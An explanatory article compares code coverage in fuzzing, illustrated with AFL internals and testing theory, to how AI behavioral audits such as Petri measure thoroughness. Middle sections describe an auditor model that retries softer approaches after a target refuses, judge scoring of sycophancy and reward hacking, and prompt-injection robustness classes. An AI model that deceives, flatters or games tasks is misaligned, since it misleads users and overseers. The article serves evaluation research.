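# Code coverage as a measure of fuzzing, and what could play its part in behavioral audits of AI models

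## Fuzzing, code coverage and behavioral audits explained

Fuzzing is a method of testing software. A program called a fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, many of them malformed, runs a target program on them and checks for failures. The name dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that feeds a stream of random characters to another program (Manès, Han and colleagues, *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, 2018). Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft fuzz software as part of development to find security holes before attackers do.

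Code coverage is the share of a program's parts that a set of tests executes. Many fuzzers use it while they run to choose which inputs to vary next. Testers use it afterwards to judge how thorough the testing was, for handwritten tests as well as fuzzing.

Behavioral audits are a newer kind of testing that searches for unwanted behavior in AI models, such as deception or flattery. One language model invents situations and plays them out with the model under test, and another reads the transcripts and scores them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used an auditing tool of this kind, Petri, in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. When an audit finds nothing, the model may be well behaved or the search may have been too narrow. Software testers face the same doubt when a program passes all its tests, and they usually address it by measuring coverage. Whether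 auditors could do something similar depends on what coverage measures and how well it works for ordinary programs.

### Four kinds of coverage on one small function

The Python function below computes the price that a shop prints on a receipt. `total` is the sum charged, and `items` is the number of items in the order, which is always at least one. Members and coupon holders get one item free. A customer can ask for the price per paid item instead of the total.

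```
1  def receipt_price(total, items, member, coupon, per_item):
2      paid = items
3      if member or coupon:
4          paid = paid - 1        # one item is free
5      if per_item:
6          price = total / paid
7      else:
8          price = total
9      return price
```

Line 6 hides a fault. If a member orders a single item and asks for the price per item, `paid` is zero and the program crashes. Here are five tests, all with a total of 30:

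| Test | items | member | coupon | per_item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | yes | no | yes | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | yes | no | no | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | no | no | no | 30 |
| 4 | 3 | no | yes | yes | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | no | no | yes | 10 |

Every result is correct, so every test passes.

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. Tests 1 and 2 together do this, but the customer is a member in both, so neither test shows what happens when the condition on line 3 is false. Branch coverage includes that case because it requires every outcome of every decision to occur. The function has two if-statements with two outcomes each, which makes four branches. Tests 1 and 2 cover three of them, for a branch coverage of 75%, while tests 1 and 3 cover all four.

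So two tests reach 100% branch coverage without triggering the fault. Test 1 has the free item and the per-item price, but its order is for three items. Test 3 has a one-item order, but neither the free item nor the per-item price. The crash requires all three conditions at once, and no test in the suite combines them.

Path coverage is stricter because it requires tests to follow every complete path from the start of the function to its end. Tests 1, 2, 3 and 5 follow all four paths through this function but still miss the crash, which depends on the value of `items` as well as on the path. Path coverage also quickly becomes impractical. Twenty independent if-statements in a row give more than a million paths, and a program with a loop can have infinitely many. For that reason, Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, judged the criterion too strong to be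 useful for most programs.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision, such as the two combined on line 3, can change the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show this for `member`, because the coupon is absent in both and the outcome changes with membership. Tests 4 and 3 show it for `coupon`. These tests also produce both outcomes of line 5, which completes MC/DC for the function. If the programmer had forgotten the coupon and written only `if member`, tests 1 and 3 would still have passed with full branch coverage, but test 4 would have revealed the mistake by returning 10 instead of 15.

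MC/DC comes from aviation. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) explains its role in DO-178B, then the main document developers used to get US approval for airborne software. DO-178B required statement coverage for software at levels A to C, branch coverage as well at levels A and B, and MC/DC only at level A, the most critical. Testing every combination of conditions in a decision with n inputs takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of n + 1. Software from five airborne systems included two expressions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests per second, testing all combinations of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

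The five tests in the table satisfy all four criteria, but none of them exposes the division by zero. Still, a suite that never executes line 6 cannot expose a fault there. *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) gives the testers' usual formula, that coverage is "necessary but not sufficient to expose bugs."

### Oracles, mutants and adequacy criteria

A test can execute a fault without revealing it. Detecting the fault takes an oracle, which is whatever decides that a run went wrong. Division by zero needs no special oracle, because Python stops with an error. But if line 4 subtracted 2 instead, Test 1 would return 30 rather than 15 without crashing, and only an oracle that had the correct price could detect the error. Fuzzers began with crash detectors. They can now also use sanitizers, which catch errors such as illegal memory access as they happen, or differential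 testing, which compares two programs that should give the same output. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, lists both. Groce and colleagues point out that some judgments of correctness are hard to automate and need a person.

A fuzzer with a crash detector would find the fault in the receipt function by running it many times. If it draws `items` at random from 1 to 1,000 and tosses a coin for each of the three yes-or-no inputs, it will usually take all four branches within ten runs. The crash, however, needs a one-item order (1 chance in 1,000), a free item (3 in 4) and a request for the per-item price (1 in 2), so it happens about once in 2,700 runs. Coverage is already at 100% for nearly all of those runs. Testers call this saturation, meaning that further testing adds almost no new coverage.

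One could grade a set of tests directly by counting how many of the program's faults it detects, but this requires a list of all the faults, and a developer with that list would have little need for the tests. Researchers therefore often plant faults of their own. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as `paid + 1` in place of `paid - 1` on line 4. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result on it than on the original. Test 1 kills this mutant because the result changes to 7.5. Tests 1 and 3 don't kill the mutant with the forgotten coupon, but test 4 does. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests kill, excluding those whose change doesn't affect what the program does. Using this score as evidence assumes that planted faults resemble the ones programmers make, and Groce and colleagues considered that assumption poorly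 supported.

Coverage takes less work to measure than either count. Testers can also measure it when every test passes, which is when they most need a measure, because they can't tell from the passes alone whether the program is correct or the test suite is weak.

An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is sufficient. Zhu and colleagues write it as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, its specification s and a set of tests t. If the function returns true or false, it serves as a stopping rule. For example, "every branch executed" is true of tests 1 and 3 together. The function can also return a number from 0 to 1, such as 0.75 for tests 1 and 2 together. Setting a threshold turns this number into a stopping rule, as when a company requires 80% branch coverage before a release.

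### Feedback during testing, a score afterwards

Coverage is used in two ways, and people who argue about its value do not always have the same one in mind. Coverage feedback guides a fuzzer during testing. When an input executes a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps that input and varies it further. A coverage score is calculated after testing to grade how thorough the tests were. The two uses are closely related mathematically. Zhu and colleagues note that criteria for producing tests correspond one-to-one with criteria for accepting them, and they use one name for both.

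Evidence that coverage is useful as feedback does not easily carry over to its use as a score, or the reverse. Coverage is useful as feedback if inputs that reach new branches make good starting points for finding failures. One can test this by running the same fuzzer with and without feedback. Coverage is useful as a score if suites or fuzzers with higher percentages also find more faults. One can test this by comparing many suites or many fuzzers. Coverage could pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the receipt function, feedback could help a fuzzer reach line 6, but the score would not reflect the thousands of further runs it takes to find the crash.

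### How a behavioral audit works

An audit begins with a short brief called a seed instruction. One example in *Petri Concepts*, documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Petri, involves a user near the start of a manic episode who tries to win the model's support for destructive plans. The auditor, a language model, turns the brief into a scenario by writing standing instructions for the target, the model under test, and defining any tools the scenario needs. It then sends an opening message, for instance from a user who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. The target sees only what the auditor provides. After each reply, the auditor writes another message or an invented tool result, until it ends the conversation or reaches a limit on turns. If the target declines to help, the auditor can return to an earlier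 point and try a softer approach, and the target has no record of the abandoned attempt. A third model, the judge, then reads the full transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, and gives written reasons.

In a behavioral audit, the auditor does the work of a fuzzer and the judge serves as the oracle, though the judge's verdict is much less certain than a crash. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports that three judge models scoring the same Petri transcripts agreed only moderately, with values of 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

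### Conduct has no list of branches

The denominator of a coverage percentage is the total number of coverage units, the items that tests either reach or miss. In the receipt function these units are the four branches, and anyone who has the code and the definition will count the same four. A behavioral audit has no such list of units to start from.

Coverage of the code that runs a model would not show how thoroughly an audit has tested the model's behavior, because a few inputs can execute all of that code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute every line of code for every network tested, on tasks such as recognizing images and detecting malware. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a basic neural network is a series of matrix multiplications with simple operations between them. The branches in the underlying software depend mostly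 on the size of the matrices and hardly at all on the numbers inside them, so very different inputs can run the same lines and produce very different behavior.

The remaining option is to measure coverage of conduct itself, against whatever list of behaviors somebody has written down. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) advises people writing seed instructions to begin by brainstorming a wide range of possible behaviors and scenarios. It also warns that a model's absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly provoke the behavior being tested, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Users can run the whole built-in library of seeds, part of it, or seeds of their own. An auditor who runs every seed in the library has covered 100% of it, but nobody knows what share of the model's possible conduct the library represents.

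A seed instruction is also not a fixed unit in the way a branch is, because the test it produces can change with the material the auditor is given. Slater and colleagues kept the behavior under study the same but gave the auditor an existing codebase to draw on for inspiration. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task by an illegitimate shortcut) fell from 4.8 to 1.3.

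Aviation engineers faced a version of this problem. They start with requirements coverage, which checks that tests exist for everything the software should do. In principle, the requirements form a finite list of behaviors, but they cannot reveal functions that nobody intended. Hayhurst and colleagues give this as a main reason for also measuring code coverage, which can expose code that no requirement accounts for because the requirements-based tests never run it. The purpose of a behavioral audit is to find unintended behavior, so an auditor needs more than a description of how the model should behave, but has no equivalent of code coverage to supply the rest.

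*AutoPI* makes the cost of an incomplete list precise for one kind of failure, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *AutoPI* (2026) sorts attack techniques into a set of classes 𝒞 and writes R_c(f) for how well a target f withstands the best attack of class c. A target is as robust as its weakest point, the minimum of R_c(f) over all of 𝒞. A test that tries only some classes, S, measures the minimum over S, which can never be lower:

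min over S of R_c(f) ≥ min over 𝒞 of R_c(f)

The test therefore overstates the target's robustness unless S happens to include the weakest class. Applying the inequality requires knowing what belongs in 𝒞, and earlier studies of attack diversity each measured diversity over their own set of strategies.

Coverage is easy to calculate once there is a list of things to cover. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a coverage-guided tester for models that have been assigned a role, takes an outside taxonomy derived from 1,200 conversations between people and AI systems, arranges it as a grid and reports the fraction of cells covered. However, the cells describe what users do, not the ways a model can go wrong.

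The field has moved somewhat toward a shared list of harm categories. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, follows a taxonomy of hazards from the industry group ML Commons that several leading laboratories also use as a reference, though many other organizations keep their own definitions. Even shared category names would not make audits comparable. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) matched harm categories across benchmarks by their labels to see whether the benchmarks rank models alike, and cautions that prompts under the same label need not test the same thing. Two audits could each report covering 90% of identically named categories and have tested largely different behavior.

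## How coverage guides a fuzzer

A fuzzer without feedback makes each input independently of the last. If one input happens to pass the first check in a file format, the next input has to pass the same check by luck again. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves that input and varies it, so many of its later inputs also pass the first check and have to pass only the second by luck.

Michal Zalewski's American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) is one of the most widely used fuzzers of this kind. A community project, AFL++, took over AFL after it had gone 18 months without maintenance (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020, *AFL++*). AFL++ has replaced or extended many parts of AFL but keeps its basic loop.

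### The loop

1. Compile the target program with extra code, called instrumentation, that records which edges each run takes. An edge is a step from one basic block (a stretch of code that always runs from start to end) to the next.
2. Put one or more starting inputs in a queue.
3. Pick an input from the queue.
4. Make a copy and change it slightly.
5. Run the target on the changed copy.
6. If the target crashes, save the copy as a finding. Otherwise compare its edges with all those seen so far. Add the copy to the queue if anything is new, and discard it if not.
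7. Go back to step 3.

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues) gives much the same loop in 13 lines of pseudocode. The study covers 23,907 bugs in 316 projects. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, found them with the coverage-guided fuzzers AFL, libFuzzer and honggfuzz.

The loop has no natural end, and by default AFL++ runs until someone stops it. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) ran AFL++ on command-line utilities written by AI agents, and several runs were still finding new execution paths after days of fuzzing.

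The changes in step 4 are crude. AFL first works through a fixed series of changes in which it flips bits, adds and subtracts small integers, and inserts values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest possible integer. Later it combines several random changes at once and splices saved inputs together. Coverage has almost no influence on these changes, which AFL++'s *Technical Details*, Zalewski's description of the original AFL, calls "nominally blind". Coverage guides the fuzzer by determining which of the changed copies become starting points for more changes. AFL++ now labels *Technical Details* "rather outdated", although *MapDensity.md*, a newer AFL++ document, still cites it for the details of the mechanism.

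### Recording edges in a fixed-size map

AFL gives every basic block a random number when it compiles the program. It also sets aside a map of 65,536 bytes, each of which serves as a counter. Whenever the program enters a block, the instrumentation does roughly this:

```
slot = here XOR previous
map[slot] = map[slot] + 1
previous = here shifted right by one bit
```

XOR compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their bits differ. Suppose block A has the number 12 (1100 in binary) and block B has 10 (1010). When the program goes from A to B, `previous` is 6 (0110), which is A's number shifted right by one bit. 10 XOR 6 is 12, so counter 12 goes up. When the program goes from B to A, `previous` is 5 (0101) and counter 9 goes up. Without the shift, both steps would use counter 6, and AFL could not tell the two directions apart. Every block that loops straight back to itself would use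 counter 0.

Recording edges captures more than recording blocks. A run through A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks, but they share only the edge from A to B. Zalewski preferred edges because security holes more often come from an unexpected transition than from reaching a new block.

AFL's coverage map has a fixed size, which makes it quick to check, but two edges can share the same counter. About 0.75% of edges collide in a program with 1,000 branch points, 7% in one with 10,000, and 30% in one with 50,000. If a new edge falls on a counter already used by another, AFL may not detect it and may discard the input that reached it.

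AFL++ can avoid collisions by numbering the edges in sequence when it links the program. In AFL++'s example, the image library libtiff, this method instrumented 12,071 locations without a collision, while random numbering would have produced 1,046 collisions on average. The map can also grow with the program. Version 4.20c raised the maximum from 6 million edges to 4 billion, according to AFL++'s *Releases*.

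### Deciding what counts as new

AFL saves an input if it takes a new edge, but not if it only combines old edges in a new way. Tests 1 and 3 of the receipt function together take all four branches. If AFL had saved those two inputs and then tried test 2, in which a member asks for the total, it would discard test 2. The earlier tests had already taken every edge on test 2's path, though neither had followed the whole path. This rule lets AFL avoid the rapid growth in the number of paths that makes path coverage impractical.

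Edges alone would miss changes in how often a loop runs, so AFL also uses the number of times each edge is taken. It sorts these counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. AFL saves an input if it moves an edge's count into a bucket not seen before for that edge. For example, it saves an input that makes a loop run twice if earlier inputs ran it only once, but ignores a change from 47 rounds to 48. The queue of saved inputs typically grows to between 1,000 and 10,000, of which only 10–30% come from new edges and the rest from new counts.

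A one-byte counter returns to zero after 255, so an edge that runs exactly 256 times looks as if it never ran. Fioraldi and colleagues tried two fixes. Making the counter skip zero improved both coverage and speed, and AFL++ adopted this fix. Freezing the counter at 255 made the fuzzer perform worse overall.

Zalewski fuzzed GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to files, to measure what each kind of feedback contributed. He used a dummy text file as the starting input.

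| Guidance | Blocks reached | Edges reached |
|---|---|---|
| Starting file only | 156 | 163 |
| No feedback | 228 | 265 |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| New edges and hit counts | 1,765 | 2,597 |

With full feedback, AFL built a patch file with four separate changes, whereas without feedback it got only the first four bytes of one format right. The run without feedback had a similar number of execution cycles, so extra time does not explain the difference.

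In a second experiment, Zalewski started from a valid patch file and allowed only simple, fixed mutations. The fuzzer reached 1,101 blocks without feedback and 1,452 with it, a smaller gap than in the first experiment. A valid file already contains much of the structure that the fuzzer would otherwise need feedback to discover, though the restricted mutations may also have narrowed the gap. The only crash in the second experiment came with full feedback, but one crash is too few to show that full feedback finds more bugs. Both experiments used the same program and mainly measured how much code the fuzzer reached, not how many bugs it found.

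### Choosing which saved input to vary

With thousands of inputs in the queue, the fuzzer has to choose which to work on and for how long. AFL goes through the queue in order but skips most inputs. For each edge, it finds the saved input that covers the edge with the best combination of short running time and small file size. It then picks a subset of these inputs that together cover every edge seen so far. This "favored" set is usually five to ten times smaller than the queue.

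While AFL has favored inputs it has not yet fuzzed, it skips all others 99% of the time. Otherwise, it skips a non-favored input 95% of the time if it has already fuzzed it and 75% if it has not. AFL also trims inputs by deleting blocks of data and checking that the coverage map stays the same, because a random change to a shorter file is more likely to hit something that controls the program's behavior.

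*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) notes that AFL++ replaced the fixed order with a random draw that favors some inputs over others.

How many changed copies a fuzzer makes of each input also matters. In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017) ran AFL for ten minutes on `nm`, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program. The rarest 30% of paths each received only one generated input, while the busiest 10% each received between 1,000 and 100,000. Many inputs on the busy paths were invalid files that `nm` rejected early. AFL often made about 80,000 copies of a saved input each time its turn came, even if the input followed a busy path.

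AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, begins with a few copies of an input and increases the number exponentially each time that input comes up again. Its main variants also hold back inputs whose paths have already been tested disproportionately often. In 24-hour runs, AFLFast exposed six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL did not expose. AFL++ now includes AFLFast's schedules.

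### Guessing a four-byte password

The function below crashes only on the word "frog":

```
1  def unlock(word):
2      if word[0] == "f":
3          if word[1] == "r":
4              if word[2] == "o":
5                  if word[3] == "g":
6                      crash()
```

Each character is one byte, so it can take 256 values. A fuzzer that guesses all four characters at once, at random, needs 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) tries on average.

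Suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer starts with "zzzz". Most changes take no new edge, but "fzzz" gets past line 2 and takes one, so the fuzzer saves it. It then needs only an "r" in second place to get further. If the fuzzer changes the right position each time, each letter takes 256 tries on average, and the whole word takes 4 × 256 = 1,024. A real fuzzer also has to pick the right position. If it has a one in four chance of doing so, each letter takes 1,024 tries on average and the word takes 4,096. Blind guessing would take about a million times as many.

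Böhme and colleagues use a program of the same form to show how a poor schedule wastes tries. A fuzzer that always makes 65,536 altered copies of an input before moving on needs about 262,000 tries in all, because it keeps varying each input long after finding the next letter.

The same check can also take a single step:

```
1  def unlock(word):
2      if word == "frog":
3          crash()
```

A compiled program can compare four bytes in one instruction with two outcomes, equal or not equal. "frox" then takes the same edge as "zzzz", so the fuzzer discards it. The expected number of tries goes back up to 4.3 billion. At 1,000 runs per second, that takes about 50 days instead of four seconds.

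Real programs make many such comparisons, for instance to check the bytes that identify a file type. Fuzzers have several ways around them:

- **Splitting the comparison.** A compiler extension called laf-intel turns the second version of the function back into something like the first, with one comparison per byte.
- **Copying the answer.** AFL++ can record the values that a program compares and insert them into the input at different positions. Its guide usually recommends this over splitting, but it depends on the program comparing the input as it arrived, without transforming it first.
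- **Measuring how close a guess is.** LLVM's *libFuzzer* describes an optional "value profile" that counts the bits in which the two compared values differ. A count not seen before at that comparison is treated as new coverage, so the fuzzer can save an input that is only slightly closer to a match.

Checksums are harder for a fuzzer to get past. A checksum is a number that a program calculates from the rest of a file to detect damage, and almost any change to the file makes the stored number wrong. AFL++ advises developers to remove checksum checks from the version of the program that they fuzz.

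*A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) used 645,000 CPU-hours to compare AFL++'s performance over the years as it adopted new techniques. It found that some techniques helped in isolated cases, but overall progress in reaching new code had largely stalled.

### What a feedback signal needs

A feedback signal has to be quick to read, because the fuzzer reads it after every run. Böhme and colleagues note that even the most effective testing technique can do worse than blind fuzzing if it takes too long to produce each test. AFL checks its map in microseconds. It also saves time by starting the target once and cloning it for each input, which often makes fast programs run 1.5 to 2 times faster. AFL stops running inputs that take much longer than usual, even if they would reach new code. Zalewski's example is an input that improves coverage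 by 1% but runs 100 times slower.

The coverage signal also has to be nearly deterministic, so that the same input covers the same edges each time. LLVM's documentation mentions libxml, a library for reading XML files, which uses random numbers in one of its internal tables. Two similar inputs can then take different paths because of those numbers, and the fuzzer fills its queue with inputs whose coverage differs only by chance. AFL runs each newly saved input several times to check for this. Randomness also makes the findings less useful. Of the OSS-Fuzz bugs that Ding and Le Goues studied, 13% did not reproduce reliably. Developers had left 86% of those unfixed, compared with 12% of the rest.

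A third requirement is that coverage be detailed enough to register partial progress, as it is in the first version of `unlock` but not the second. LLVM's documentation shows a run on a three-letter version of the nested check. Coverage rose at the 144th, 157th, 1,345th and 1,696th inputs, each of which the fuzzer could build on, and the crash came later.

Coverage can also be too detailed. If every new path or exact loop count were enough to save an input, the queue would fill with near-duplicates, and the fuzzer would spend most of its time on them. AFL's buckets prevent much of this. According to LLVM's documentation, the value profile can make the set of saved inputs several times larger and slow the program by up to a factor of two. The right level of detail depends on the program. When Fioraldi and colleagues compared techniques within AFL++, each one improved results on some targets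 and worsened them on others.

### How developers use coverage gaps

Developers also use coverage to find what their fuzzer has missed. A bug in ntpd-rs, which synchronizes computer clocks over a network, went unnoticed because the fuzzer never reached a large part of the code. Folkert cites this case in *What is my fuzzer doing?* as a reason to stop treating a fuzzer as a black box.

Folkert then examined the fuzzer for another project, the compression library zlib-rs. Ten seconds of fuzzing without prepared examples covered 52% of the lines in the main decompression file. Starting from a collection of files compressed with many different settings raised this to 71%. Almost all the error-handling code still appeared uncovered, which was odd because a slightly damaged file should trigger it.

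The fuzzer had been reaching error-handling code that the coverage report showed as missed, because it was set not to save invalid inputs and the coverage tool re-ran only saved inputs. Once Folkert kept the invalid inputs, measured coverage rose to 74%.

Even a real gap in coverage may not be worth closing. Brandt, Castelluccio and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mind the Gap* at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. They used a fuzzer to generate inputs that reached code Firefox's regular tests never executed. A developer could turn such an input into a complete test by adding a check for the correct result.

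The researchers filed 13 bug reports proposing these partial tests. Six got no reaction, three were resolved and four stayed open after some discussion. The developers who replied mostly discussed whether the code was worth testing. One saw little value in testing a method with a single line. Another described some code as "rather derelict" but thought better tests might be worthwhile, because attackers had recently been able to exploit a related bug. In one of the three resolved cases, the developer deleted the untested method.

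Brandt and colleagues then filtered out gaps of a single line and gaps where a function only returns early after an error. This removed 23,139 of 31,783 gaps, or 73%. They applied the filter to a newer version of Firefox and asked 13 developers about some of the remaining gaps. Developers wanted tests for important edge cases and for code that handles memory in an error-prone way. They saw less point in testing a function that had not changed in ten years, or a fallback for a failure they thought would almost never happen. Some of the code already had tests, but these ran in a separate job that the coverage calculation left out.

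In a coverage percentage, an uncovered line counts the same whether it handles memory dangerously or has been obsolete for years. Deleting the obsolete line raises the percentage, even though the remaining code is no better tested.

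## What theory says about covering code and finding faults

A test has to execute a fault to detect it, but that is only the first of four steps:

1. The test reaches the fault, meaning that it executes the faulty code.
2. The fault infects the program's data, meaning that it produces a wrong value there.
3. The wrong value propagates to the output.
4. An oracle notices that the output is wrong.

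### Multiplying the four steps

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, described a way to estimate the probability of each of the first three steps by running the program. The letters stand for propagation, infection and execution. With a fourth factor for the oracle, the chance that one test detects a given fault is:

P(detect) = P(reach) × P(infect | reach) × P(propagate | infect) × P(notice | propagate)

The vertical bar means "given that". Take the version of the receipt function where the programmer forgot about coupons, so line 3 reads `if member`. Suppose every order has at least two items and a total above zero, coin tosses decide the three yes-or-no inputs, and the oracle has the correct price.

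Every test reaches line 3. The number of paid items is wrong only if the customer has a coupon but no membership, which happens in a quarter of tests. The wrong number then changes the result only if the customer asks for the price per item, which happens half the time. The table compares this fault with an earlier one, in which line 4 subtracts 2 instead of 1.

| Fault | Reach | Infect | Propagate | Notice | Detect |
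|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 3 forgets the coupon | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Line 4 subtracts 2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 |

More tests execute line 3 than line 4, yet the fault on line 3 is three times harder to detect. Ten random tests will all execute line 3, but the probability that they all miss its fault is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. If the oracle is only a crash detector, the last factor for line 3 is zero and no number of tests will detect the fault. A coverage report contains information about only the first of the four factors.

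Getting an error to propagate to the output can be the hardest step. A tester can estimate how likely this is by altering a program's data partway through a run and checking whether the output changes. *Dynamic Impact Analysis*, a dissertation that analyzed earlier code-based testing methods, concluded that propagation is important and takes substantial resources to achieve.

Groce and colleagues discuss two famous security bugs that differ in how much coverage could have helped. Heartbleed was a fault in the encryption library OpenSSL, which copied as many bytes as an incoming message specified without checking that the message contained that many. An attacker could specify too many and receive whatever lay next in memory, possibly including passwords. Tests could execute the copying line and the surrounding code any number of times without a problem, as long as no message specified more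 bytes than it contained. Even a test that specified too many bytes might not have exposed the fault. Memory-checking tools can in theory catch such a read, but OpenSSL managed its own memory in a way that made the read look valid.

The other bug, in Apple's iOS, came from an accidentally repeated line, `goto fail`, which made the program skip a check on a server's cryptographic signature. Tests could execute the repeated line without visible trouble but could never reach the check. A coverage report would have marked the check as missed, although a developer might have dismissed the gap as awkward to test.

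### The search for a sufficient set of tests

Early theorists wanted an adequacy criterion strong enough that passing the tests would show that a program is correct. In 1975, Goodenough and Gerhart proposed two requirements for such a criterion, which Zhu and colleagues describe in their survey. A criterion is reliable if the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, for every fault in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal that fault.

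Branch coverage is valid for the original receipt function but not reliable. Tests 1 and 3 cover every branch and pass. If we add a test in which a member orders one item and asks for the price per item, the larger set still covers every branch but fails. A rule that required full branch coverage using only orders of two or more items would be reliable, because such tests always pass, but not valid, because none of them can trigger the division by zero.

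If a criterion were both reliable and valid, a single adequate test set that passed would prove the program correct. If the program had a fault, validity would guarantee that some adequate set fails, and reliability would then make every adequate set fail. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements. Weyuker and Ostrand added in 1980 that any criterion meets at least one of them on any given program, so meeting only one is trivial.

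*Test Case Selection and Adequacy* (2007), a textbook chapter, says that proving a test set adequate in this ideal sense is as hard as proving the program correct. Practical criteria therefore identify inadequacies instead. For example, if the specification treats two cases differently and no test checks the difference, the tester knows that something is missing. The tester can't conclude anything as definite when a criterion reveals no gap.

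In 1986, Elaine Weyuker listed properties that any sensible criterion for adequate testing should have. Every program should have some adequate test set, but the criterion should not always require every possible input. Adding tests to an adequate set should never make it inadequate, and an empty set should never be adequate. Other axioms covered what adequate testing does not guarantee. Tests that are adequate for a whole program, for instance, may not be adequate for its parts. A program might call a division routine only with positive numbers, which leaves the routine's handling of zero untested.

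The axioms exposed defects in some testing criteria. Mutation testing, as its inventors first defined it, required the program to give correct output on every test. Adding a test that revealed a fault could therefore turn an adequate set into an inadequate one. Some criteria based on how data moves through a program could not be satisfied for certain programs, because they required paths that no input can follow. Researchers redefined them to require only what some input can exercise. With the same exemption, statement coverage would not have required a test to run Apple's skipped signature check, since no input could reach it.

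Critics objected that most criteria satisfy Weyuker's axioms, so the axioms give little help in choosing a criterion. The axioms also do not connect adequacy to the number of faults a test set finds.

### A stricter criterion can find fewer faults

One criterion subsumes another if every test set that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Path coverage subsumes branch coverage, which subsumes statement coverage. Frankl and Weyuker proved in 1993 that a criterion can find fewer faults than one it subsumes.

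The rule about orders of two or more items shows why. It subsumes branch coverage, since any test set that satisfies it also covers every branch. But a tester who writes tests only to satisfy the rule will never try a one-item order, and so will miss the crash, while one who aims for branch coverage might happen to try it. The example is contrived, but any stricter criterion can have the same effect if it steers testers toward inputs that fail less often.

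Zhu proved in 1996 that subsumption does imply better fault detection if the tester chooses inputs without regard to the criterion and uses it only to decide when to stop. Under the stricter criterion, the tester then runs every test they would have run under the weaker one, and perhaps more. The advantage comes from the extra tests, so experiments on coverage and fault detection have to account for the size of the test suites.

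### One test from each group, or the same number at random

Each coverage unit defines a group of inputs that exercise it. Full coverage means taking at least one test from each group. Researchers call this partition testing when the groups do not overlap, and the obvious baseline is the same number of tests chosen at random.

Suppose a program has 100 possible inputs, of which 8 fail, and the tester can run two tests. A random test misses the failures with probability 0.92, so two random tests detect at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.92², or about 0.154. If the tester instead divides the inputs into two groups and runs one random test from each, the probability that both tests miss is the product of the two groups' miss probabilities.

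| How the tester chooses two tests | Calculation | Chance of detecting a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100 inputs | 1 − 0.92 × 0.92 | 0.154 |
| One from each group of 50, with 4 failures in each | 1 − 0.92 × 0.92 | 0.154 |
| One from each group of 50, with all 8 failures in one | 1 − 0.84 × 1 | 0.160 |
| One harmless input, and one from the other 99 | 1 − 1 × 91/99 | 0.081 |
| One from a group of 10 that holds all 8 failures, and one from the other 90 | 1 − 0.2 × 1 | 0.800 |
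| One from a group of exactly the 8 failures, and one from the other 92 | 1 − 0 × 1 | 1 |

The random row allows the same input to come up twice. Leung, Tse and colleagues note in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* that theorists usually make this assumption, though it is less realistic, because it simplifies the mathematics. Ruling out repeats here raises the chance only from 0.1536 to 0.1543.

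Dividing the inputs can thus halve the chance of detection, leave it unchanged or make detection certain. Weyuker and Jeng (1991) found in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that groups of equal size with equal numbers of tests never do worse than random choice. In the example, the failure rates of two equal groups must average 8%. The chance of a miss is the product of the two pass rates. Because these rates have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. The chance of detection is therefore lowest when failures are spread evenly, and even then it is the same as with random choice.

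*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) describes the extension to groups of unequal size. If the number of tests from each group is proportional to the group's size, the tester never does worse than random choice, wherever the failures lie. No other allocation guarantees this for every program. With groups of 1 and 99 inputs, the tester would need 99 tests from the large group for every test from the small one. Branch coverage has no such guarantee because it requires one test per branch, whether the branch handles nearly all inputs or one in a million.

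Proportional allocation is a cautious rule for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and its benefits can be modest. In one experiment on published programs with planted errors, dividing the inputs into equal-sized groups and running one test from each improved on random choice by about 7.5% on average.

### Simulations and their assumptions

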